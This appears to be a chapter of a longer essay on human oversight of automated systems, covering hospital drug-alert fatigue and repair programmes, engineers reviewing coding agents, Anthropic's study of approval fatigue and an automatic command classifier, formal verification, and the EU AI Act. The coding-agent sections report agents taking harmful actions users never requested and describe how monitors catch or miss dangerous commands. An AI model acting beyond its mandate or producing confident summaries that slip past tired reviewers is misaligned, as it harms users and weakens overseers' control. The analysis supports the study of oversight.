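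A hospital could prevent wrong overrides by making all overrides harder. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2010 trial by Strom and colleagues of an alert that came close to Pasquale's example of software that "decides everything". The alert made it almost impossible for doctors to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the comparison group. But the trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients.

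### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts unread because so many are useless. Suppose one alert in 50 is useful and each takes ten seconds to read. A doctor then spends more than eight minutes reading for each useful alert, and on a busy ward may reasonably decide to stop reading them. The doctor then dismisses the useful alert too, because it looks much like the other 49.

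The result resembles automation complacency, in which people stop checking software because it is usually right, except that here doctors stop checking because the software is usually wrong. So telling doctors to trust the software more would help little unless someone also removed the useless alerts.

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had 419 alerts, covering much more than drugs, that together fired 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work. These figures are consistent with alert fatigue but don't prove it, because the records look much the same whether a doctor reads an alert carefully and rejects it for a good reason or just clicks it away.

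### Complaints as fault reports

The Boston study began when a student researcher at Partners, who was going through overrides, happened to notice that some of the comments sounded angry. Aaron and colleagues then examined the comments on all the hospital group's rule-based advisories, not only those about drugs, from May 2015 to March 2017. Of the 282 rules that had fired, 120 had at least ten comments.

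For each of the 120 rules, the researchers randomly selected up to 50 comments, 4,868 in all. One researcher compared the comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classified a rule as broken if it had fired even once against its own stated logic, and as improvable if it ignored an important fact in the chart. A second researcher reviewed each classification. They found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with no fault.

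| Purpose of the rule | A comment | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of low potassium in patients on digoxin | "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" | A word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged blood sample) in place of a number set it off |
| Recommend a beta blocker for coronary artery disease | "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" | Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the rule left out its drug class |
| Remind doctors to check blood levels of cyclosporine | "cyclosporine is eye drops!" | The rule ignored how the patient took the drug |

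Correcting the digoxin rule cut its alerts from 977 to 474 a week, but correcting the cyclosporine rule did not significantly change how often it produced alerts.

The definition of "broken" is strict, since it includes rules that misfired once but may have been right thousands of times. But the researchers did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, some of which must also have had faults.

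Reading thousands of comments takes time, so the researchers tested three ways of choosing which rules to investigate first. Picking 20 of the 120 rules at random would find about 12 faulty ones. Picking the 20 that doctors commented on most often found only eight. A list of words and punctuation that suggested annoyance found 16, and a machine-learning classifier found 17. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so Partners still has people read them all. The team in charge of the rules now gets them in a daily email, with the cranky ones highlighted.

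Doctors write override comments in response to alerts, so the comments can reveal only the faults of alerts that appear. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that an alert's failure to fire is particularly hard to detect, and that malfunctions often last a long time. Common causes include software upgrades, changes to codes and accidental edits to a rule. The digoxin correction may have created such a fault. As Aaron and colleagues describe it, the new version fires only for a numerical result below 3.0, which would end the warning for patients with no recent test.

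### Clickbusters

At Partners, clinicians complained and a specialist team repaired the alerts, but Vanderbilt asked clinicians to do much of the repair work themselves, in a programme called Clickbusters. Many of the volunteers had already trained to build content for the hospital's record system. Each chose an alert and followed ten steps. They studied its logic, history and acceptance rate, then read a sample of cases and the comments on them. They checked the medical evidence and asked whether the alert should exist. After discussing a change with the people it would affect, they or the hospital's technical staff built, tested and released it, then monitored the results. The programme's sponsors or a clinical committee decided on the recommended changes, according to VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022).

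The organisers made it a contest. They ranked each alert from 1 to 10 for burden, meaning how much it bothered people, and for complexity, and scored the work as follows:

points = (burden + complexity) × (analysis + design + build + evaluation)

Analysis earned up to 4 points, design 2, building 4 and evaluation 5. For an alert with a burden of 10 and a complexity of 8, a volunteer who did everything except the evaluation got (10 + 8) × 10 = 180 points, and one who also evaluated the change got (10 + 8) × 15 = 270. The winner of each round received a golden mouse trophy and a $250 gift card.

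| | March to May 2020 | June to September 2020 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Changed | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Turned off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Left as they were | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Fewer firings per week | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

The fall in firings, about 15%, is adjusted for changes in how often the untouched alerts fired. But a single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the 71,227 firings eliminated. A primary care physician without the hospital's certificate in building alerts identified it. The total also exceeds the number of interruptive alerts the hospital started with, so many of the alerts removed had never interrupted anyone. McCoy and colleagues counted firings and did not measure whether patients were safer or whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

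A prize for removing the most clicks could tempt people to delete useful warnings. The committees and the required review of evidence guard against this, and the volunteers left 32 alerts alone. Some of the best changes kept the information and removed only the interruption. One volunteer replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the child's chart.

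The programme's leaders spent about 120 hours preparing the course and the data, and participants each spent from two hours to more than 20. Vanderbilt had about 70 trained builders, a resource most smaller hospitals lack.

### Why an override is a poor label

Machine learning seems to offer an easier way to reduce alerts. A hospital already has thousands of recorded overrides, so it could use them to train a model to predict which alerts doctors will dismiss, and then suppress those alerts. *Building the movement*, the website of a wider Clickbusters campaign, describes the potential for AI to learn from clinicians' behaviour and identify low-value alerts.

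A model trained on prescribers' responses to alerts would treat every override as a sign that the alert was wrong. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, prescribers overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of the advice about kidney function, so the model would rate the two kinds of alert as about equally useless. Yet chart reviewers found that prescribers were nearly always right to override the allergy warnings and nearly always wrong to override the kidney advice. Suppressing both would spare doctors many pointless allergy warnings, but it would also withhold kidney advice that they should have followed.

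Doctors often override an alert without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a blood pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease that doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the doctor chose a reason such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" or "will review chart". These doctors were putting off a decision, often sensibly, and some may have followed the advice a week later.

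The recorded reasons are often too poor to sort such cases out. At two Saudi hospitals, doctors and other staff gave no reason for 37.7% of about 4.2 million overrides, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. The Boston method depends on doctors putting their complaints into words, but *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at the Saudi hospitals typed a comment for fewer than one override in 200, and that 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

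People also ignore good machine-learned advice when they are tired. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports a four-week trial of SHAKED, a support system built on language models, in a busy emergency department. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, but the share of doctors using it fell from 68% to 30%. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. A system that learned from this behaviour might rate its late-shift advice as worse.

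Acceptances are also unreliable labels. A doctor may accept a wrong alert out of automation bias. And when a doctor changes a prescription in response to an alert, nobody learns whether the original drugs would have harmed the patient, which is the same selective-labels problem as in the bail studies.

### A usable feedback loop

Overrides are still useful for deciding where to look. The Boston and Vanderbilt methods, with some additions to deal with alerts that fail to fire, suggest a loop of five steps:

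1. Log. The software records each alert, the version of the rule, the facts it used, the doctor's response and any comment.
2. Sample. Reviewers draw cases at random from both overridden and accepted alerts, and from similar patients for whom no alert appeared. They add cases with angry comments but keep these separate, because such cases are not typical.
3. Adjudicate. Two clinicians who did not treat the patient read the chart and decide whether the alert was right and whether the response was right. These are separate questions, since a doctor can have a good reason to override a correct warning. A third clinician settles disagreements.
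4. Change. Someone with authority over the rule corrects it, narrows it, moves it to a less intrusive place or turns it off, and records why.
5. Retest. The hospital runs the new version on the adjudicated cases and on new patients, then keeps checking it after release.

The adjudicated cases, unlike the raw overrides, are suitable for training a model. The hospital doesn't need to review every override, because a random sample of 100 charts is enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of overrides were correct. Finding rare, dangerous mistakes takes a larger or more targeted search.

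A hospital can do the retest through what *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) calls silent deployment. The system runs on current patients and stores its output without showing it to anyone, and researchers later compare the output with what happened. Because no doctor sees the advice, it can't influence the result. The test cases must include both patients who should set off the alert and patients who should not. For the digoxin rule, one test patient with no potassium result would have shown whether the correction had gone too far.

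### Oversight after launch

Few published accounts of AI in hospitals describe a loop like this. In November 2026, Yesil reported in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, and his claim that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live is stronger than the finding, since a team may monitor its system without writing about it.

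Other work suggests that the gap is partial. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals did some monitoring after introducing AI in 2024, while 47.4% did not check its accuracy. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications on developing and evaluating decision support and found no framework that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring a product once it was on the market.

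A doctor who spots an error may not know whom to tell. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026), a study of two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service, found that procedures were unclear when a clinician and the AI disagreed. Plans for monitoring the systems, and rules for when to stop using them, were among the less complete preparations at launch. By then, a hospital has usually used up its money and its doctors' goodwill getting the system running. It could avoid this problem by naming the people who will read the overrides, and setting aside time for them to do so, before it switches the system on.

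### Experts who train their replacements

Pasquale told FUTURES Podcast that his whole book came from the worry that experts who correct software are helping to replace themselves. He said that when the makers of legal software welcomed his criticism of a will-writing program, one possible response was to surrender and say, "Let me join your company". He warns his students that somebody will probably automate their daily work if it could be completely routine and predictable.

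Most of the hospital corrections could be built into the software. Carvedilol is a beta blocker in every hospital, so once the rule includes it, no doctor has to point out the omission again. The doctors who complained lost nothing, because the alert assists with a decision they still make, and a better alert saves them time without taking any of their work. By contrast, a lawyer who corrects a will-writing program improves a product that clients can buy instead of hiring the lawyer. Pasquale's worry therefore applies much more to substitutive automation than to complementary automation.

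Pasquale replies that some questions have no clear answer for software to learn. This is most convincing when the right answer depends on what a particular person wants. A patient may have to weigh a higher risk of bleeding against a lower risk of stroke, and no vendor can decide that for everyone in advance. The reply is weaker for questions that are merely difficult, because Microsoft's results suggest that a machine can do better than a doctor on a hard diagnosis even when no one has settled how to make it. The unsettled questions Pasquale relies on may become fewer as machines improve, and he gives no reason to think that enough will remain to support a profession.

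AI can also help improve alerts. For *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, researchers at Vanderbilt asked ChatGPT in 2023 to improve seven alerts that people had already reviewed for Clickbusters. Clinicians rated its suggestions alongside the human ones, and nine of the 20 highest-rated were ChatGPT's. ChatGPT competed well with the people who wrote suggestions, though clinicians still judged which ones were good.

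Drug-safety alerts will always need some repair, because new drugs arrive, guidelines change and software upgrades break rules that used to work. But this work may not employ many people. At Vanderbilt, 24 volunteers reviewed a fifth of the hospital's alerts in two three-month rounds, alongside their normal jobs.

Experts who expect to lose work if they correct a system have a good reason to keep quiet about its errors, which then go unfixed. Pasquale wants care workers to help improve the systems they use, through reports and through monitoring after a product goes on sale. Someone would have to pay for that. At Vanderbilt, a trophy and a gift card were enough, because the volunteers and their colleagues would also see fewer useless alerts. Such small rewards would be unlikely to persuade a lawyer to help a software company take the lawyer's clients.

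## Software engineers reviewing the work of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in plain language, such as "add a password reset page", then plans the work, edits files, runs commands and tests the result. The software engineer who works with it can refuse any step and throw away the finished code. This power can be hard to use well, because requests for approval are as frequent as drug alerts and wrong code can look as plausible as a wrong diagnosis. An engineer can face more requests in a day than the 84 alerts that Vanderbilt's volunteers reviewed in two rounds.

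### What engineers do now

Agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and programmers elsewhere use them heavily too. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of its agent Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about what they still do when working with agents. Before a task started, the developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. They could watch and interrupt the agent, though most rarely did. Afterwards they reviewed the code, the part they talked about most.

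Those interviews took place in July and August 2025, and habits seem to have changed since. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, found that they break problems into smaller parts less often when they work with AI. Their answers also suggested that they trust AI-written code more than other people's, and the survey concludes that even reading code is becoming less relevant. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed review to other agents more than any other supervisory task. Some still read the code themselves after several rounds of agent review, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

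### Why errors are hard to notice

Engineers reviewing code they didn't write see only the result and have to work out why each line is there. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that reading an agent's code was like reading someone else's handwriting. Another, who wanted to change something as small as a font size, first spent quite a while understanding the code because the agent had written it.

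Agents can write code faster than engineers can review it. Suppose an engineer can carefully read 200 lines an hour. Reviewing a colleague who writes 100 lines a day takes half an hour, but reviewing agents that produce 3,000 lines a day would take 15 hours. The engineer has to skim, let code through unread, or slow the agents down. When a reviewer asks an agent to fix one fault, it may also change code elsewhere, so developers feel they have to read everything again. One developer found that an agent corrected halfway through a task didn't get back on track, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over.

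The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, although a plan shows only what it was going to do. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent that misunderstood the task may build the same misunderstanding into its tests. They glanced at summaries and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". The developer had the time and permission to object but may have lacked the skill to know when to.

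Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some of them are sensible. A developer who was building a prototype let the agent "run wild", while another, working on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer's knowledge of it. The study doesn't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because nobody checked the code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to review than the long ones agents now take on.

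### Whether weak review has caused outages

A run of large failures in November 2026 prompted warnings about unreviewed AI code. Microsoft's cloud office services went down for about a day on 12 November, and the next day the FAA halted every departing flight in the United States for over four hours. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, writes that neither failure has been linked to AI. The Microsoft outage is the best-documented case. According to Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Microsoft's initial report traced the outage to a fix released in July. The fix had a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it was in use around the world for more than three months. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

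Ordinary code review also misses serious faults, so a fair test of agent-written code would compare it with code that people wrote and reviewed. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. That figure comes without such a comparison, and a large organisation that uses agents for long enough will probably have at least one such outage.

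AI also contributed to some of the November failures by uncovering security flaws. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that IT teams were rushing to fix these flaws, and that some of their patches brought systems down. If AI finds flaws faster than people can test the repairs, review can fail even when people write the repairs themselves.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic has published the most detailed company account of human approval failing, though it concerns an agent's actions more than its finished code. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Like alert fatigue, it comes from too many interruptions that turn out not to matter.

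According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is little evidence of inattention, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Two other figures are more informative: a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections must be ordinary changes of mind, but people evidently engage more with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones.

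The Decoder reported Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This moves them from the approving role Pasquale describes towards the monitoring role Bainbridge describes.

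To find out how well people check commands, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The company then gave the same commands to an automatic classifier meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

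| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the check alone, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

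These testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so engineers at work may do better. The study also measured only c, the share of errors caught, and a check that blocked everything would score 100% on this measure. However, Anthropic reports in its account of building the check that it wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless actions in real use. The company had a commercial reason to like this result, since it also reports that business customers using the check complete about 25% more code changes.

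Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In this sample, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with the automatic check included a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The direction agrees with the experiment, but the size of the difference is uncertain. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own settings.

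Anthropic responded by asking users to approve fewer actions. From August 2026, the automatic check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. This approach focuses human attention on the most important actions, but it relies on people who seldom examine commands being able to judge the few that matter.

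### Learning to program with AI

Engineers have usually learned to recognise faulty code by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether they still learn when AI helps with the work. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

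The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 100. The AI did not make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

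The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them. The gap was narrowest on reading code, which both groups had practised. A reviewer needs both skills, but debugging is closer to catching an agent's mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

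| Way of using the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
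| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked the AI for explanations learned about as much as those who worked without it. The two top scorers let the AI write the code, as the full delegators did, and differed mainly in what they asked it next. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach. More curious programmers may ask more questions and learn more whatever tool they have.

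*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises the same problem of self-selection and describes experiments with opposite results. In a study of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was mainly among those who had asked for explanations. In other trials, with 1,222 people in all, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. So AI does not always damage learning, and an employer would do better to teach engineers how to use it than to ban it. A trial that randomly assigned how people used AI would show whether such teaching works.

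Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less thought from the user, but they did not test this. Scheduled practice without AI may also be hard to enforce. In their first pilot study, about 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions only reduced this to about 25%.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

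Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that fatigue and lost learning reinforce each other. As in Bainbridge's plants, people who leave the work to a machine get less practice in the skills they need to check it, and a stream of routine requests also wears down their attention. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that this could create a feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains the next model, approvals from tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage even less careful review.

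The evidence supports parts of this chain. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session shows attention fading, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows people failing to acquire a skill. Neither shows experienced engineers losing a skill they had. The disputed Polish colonoscopy study is closer evidence of that kind of loss. Nobody has yet shown the feedback loop operating in a coding agent, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a possibility. Passi also worked on the interview study, so the two papers are not independent evidence of developers' shortcuts.

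Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but argue that explanations can mislead and that no display relieves the exhaustion of approving actions for hours.

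A third objection is that better-behaved AI will make close oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on users' preferences depends on the same weakened judgement. The objection deserves more weight than they give it. The arithmetic of override shows that a person checking a very accurate machine must be very selective about overriding it to do any good. If agents keep improving, approving every command will become even less worthwhile. But that is a reason to choose more carefully which decisions reach a person, and much of what they propose would do that.

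Under one proposal, organisations would specify what an agent may do without approval. It might freely edit its own copy of the code, for example, but need a person's consent to change customer records. Automatic checks would first handle anything that needs no judgement. The reviewer would then see a finished batch of related changes instead of forty separate commands with no visible purpose. Employers would also give reviewers breaks and regular work without AI, and drop targets that reward the amount of output alone.

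Others have designed ways to direct the reviewer's attention. With *Waypoint* (2026), the developer reviews a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests of success before authorising the agent. The tool keeps the accepted plan beside the evidence of what the agent did, so the developer can check whether they match. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) suggests marking which parts of a change follow the project's usual conventions and which are new, so that people read the new parts most closely.

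### Measuring the quality of oversight

An organisation can log that a person approved every change without knowing whether anyone looked at the changes. Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring oversight directly. Signs of trouble would include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. Reviewers might also disagree with the agent less and less, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

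If reviewers rejected 8% of an agent's changes in January and 4% in June, either the agent has improved or the reviewers have become less careful. Their team can tell which by planting errors in the changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 50 of 100 planted errors in January and 49 in June, the agent has probably improved. If they caught only 30 in June, they have become less careful or less able. The test has to be about this large, because reliably detecting a fall from 50% to 30% takes more than 90 planted errors each time. The team would have to pool its reviewers' results and remove every planted error before releasing the software.

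Gan and Gan would use similar tests to find out whether reviewers defer too much to an automatic checker. They would include sound code to count false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use them for other purposes. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Engineers who expected a bad appraisal instead would have reason to only appear vigilant.

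### Proof in place of reading

Engineers can confirm some properties of a program without reading its code. Formal verification involves stating a property precisely and proving mathematically that the program has it. A separate program, the proof checker, checks every step. Fatigue doesn't affect the checker, and it rejects a faulty proof no matter who or what wrote it.

Formal verification used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No team of reviewers could read that much, but they don't need to because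 a proof checker can check the proofs.

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. This testing can miss an input that causes a fault, whereas a proof covers all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved for 239 of these existing programs that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs concern the compiled code that a computer runs, so they also cover faults introduced when software translates source code into machine instructions.

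People still have to decide what to prove. Suppose an engineer asks for a function that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The engineer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, and no proof checker will detect that this requirement is missing. Similarly, the corrected potassium alert in Boston could have passed a proof check while still leaving out patients with no recent test.

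Someone also has to judge whether the proof applies to the software in use. Claude's proofs assume a model of one kind of processor and of the Linux operating system, and they don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach. A library that never crashes can also give wrong answers. It takes one sentence to specify that software never crashes, but to specify that it charges every customer the right amount, someone has to know what the company promised its customers, including the exceptions.

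One developer in the interview study already wanted to work in roughly this way, with people fully responsible for the tests and the code a "black box" that AI could rewrite at will. Proofs would make that safer than tests do, if people spent the time they saved on the specification. People would also have to examine the AI's repairs. In some cases Claude patched a bug before proving that a library could not crash. The same proof would hold if a patch made the library reject an unusual but valid file, and only someone who knew what the library's users needed would object.

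## Override in law: the EU AI Act and American health-care bills

Software engineers can usually throw away an agent's code without risking their jobs, but nurses may be less free to ignore a hospital's software, and bank clerks may be less free to ignore a credit score. Lawmakers have tried to secure that freedom. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build and staff some AI systems so that a person can override them. American bills would protect health workers who override AI systems, chiefly from their employers. Little of this is in force. The EU has postponed these requirements, the federal American bill is still a proposal, and California's governor vetoed the state's version on 30 September 2026.

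### What the AI Act asks of makers and employers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants, rates creditworthiness or helps judges research facts and law, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act largely leaves out airliners, which have their own safety law, and ordinary coding agents.

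Article 14 sets the duties of the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
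3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The 737 MAX shows why the words "safe state" matter. Its cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the Ethiopian Airlines crew with an aircraft they could barely hold level.

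The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 26 covers the deployer, meaning the hospital, bank or employer that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell the provider about problems, suspend use if the system presents a serious risk, and keep the logs for at least six months. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An overseer who misses an error does not pay the fine.

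Together the two articles cover most of what a person needs to override a machine, but neither specifies how much time the person should have. A bank could train its staff well, give them full authority and then expect them to review a loan application every 40 seconds. A regulator or a court would have to decide whether that counts as giving them "necessary support". The Act also doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch, and unlike the recency rules for pilots and reactor operators, it doesn't require regular unaided practice. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since wrong advice misled even the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial.

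### Later dates and late standards

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amended dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The duties will not apply to most systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly. A company that today buys software to screen job applicants therefore has no duty yet under Article 26 to train anyone to overrule it.

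The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request, and one draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act, so most companies will probably use the standard to interpret Article 14.

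A general standard can require a provider to specify who should oversee a system, what that person must be able to see, and how the provider tested the controls. It can hardly set one acceptable rate of missed errors for job applications, loans and medical scans, so someone will still have to choose a rate for each use. A standard that requires only documents would let a company comply without finding out whether its overseers catch any errors.

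### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human overseers catch discrimination by an AI, which is one purpose of oversight. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some worked with a system designed to be fair and others with one that discriminated, and they were equally likely to follow either one. Overseers who were catching discrimination would presumably have rejected the biased system's advice more often.

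The participants weren't making real loans or hiring real people, and they might have been more careful if they had been. But the result is unsurprising, because discrimination is rarely visible in a single case. A recruiter who sees a low score for one woman can't tell whether the system underrates women or the applicant is weak. The pattern appears only when someone compares the scores of hundreds of similar men and women, just as the sepsis model's failures appeared only across many cases. Article 14 relies heavily on the person who handles individual cases, who is poorly placed to see this kind of error.

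### Green's objection and the replies to it

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, had already argued that laws of this kind can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that an official may depart from the machine's advice, and some require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

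He argues first that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, since they defer to wrong advice, override right advice, and do no better when given explanations of the software's advice. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency that wants to use a doubtful risk score can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. If that official can't reliably correct the score, the public gets only a false sense of security, and the agency can blame the official when the score is wrong.

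Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Other scholars have been less pessimistic. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the lawyers Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that correcting errors is only one of nine roles a person may play beside a machine. An official may also be there to give reasons to someone who loses a benefit, or to treat them with dignity, and could do this well while catching few of the machine's mistakes. The reply is sound, but it helps only if the law specifies which role the official should play. Under Article 14, oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Green's evidence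 bears directly on that aim.

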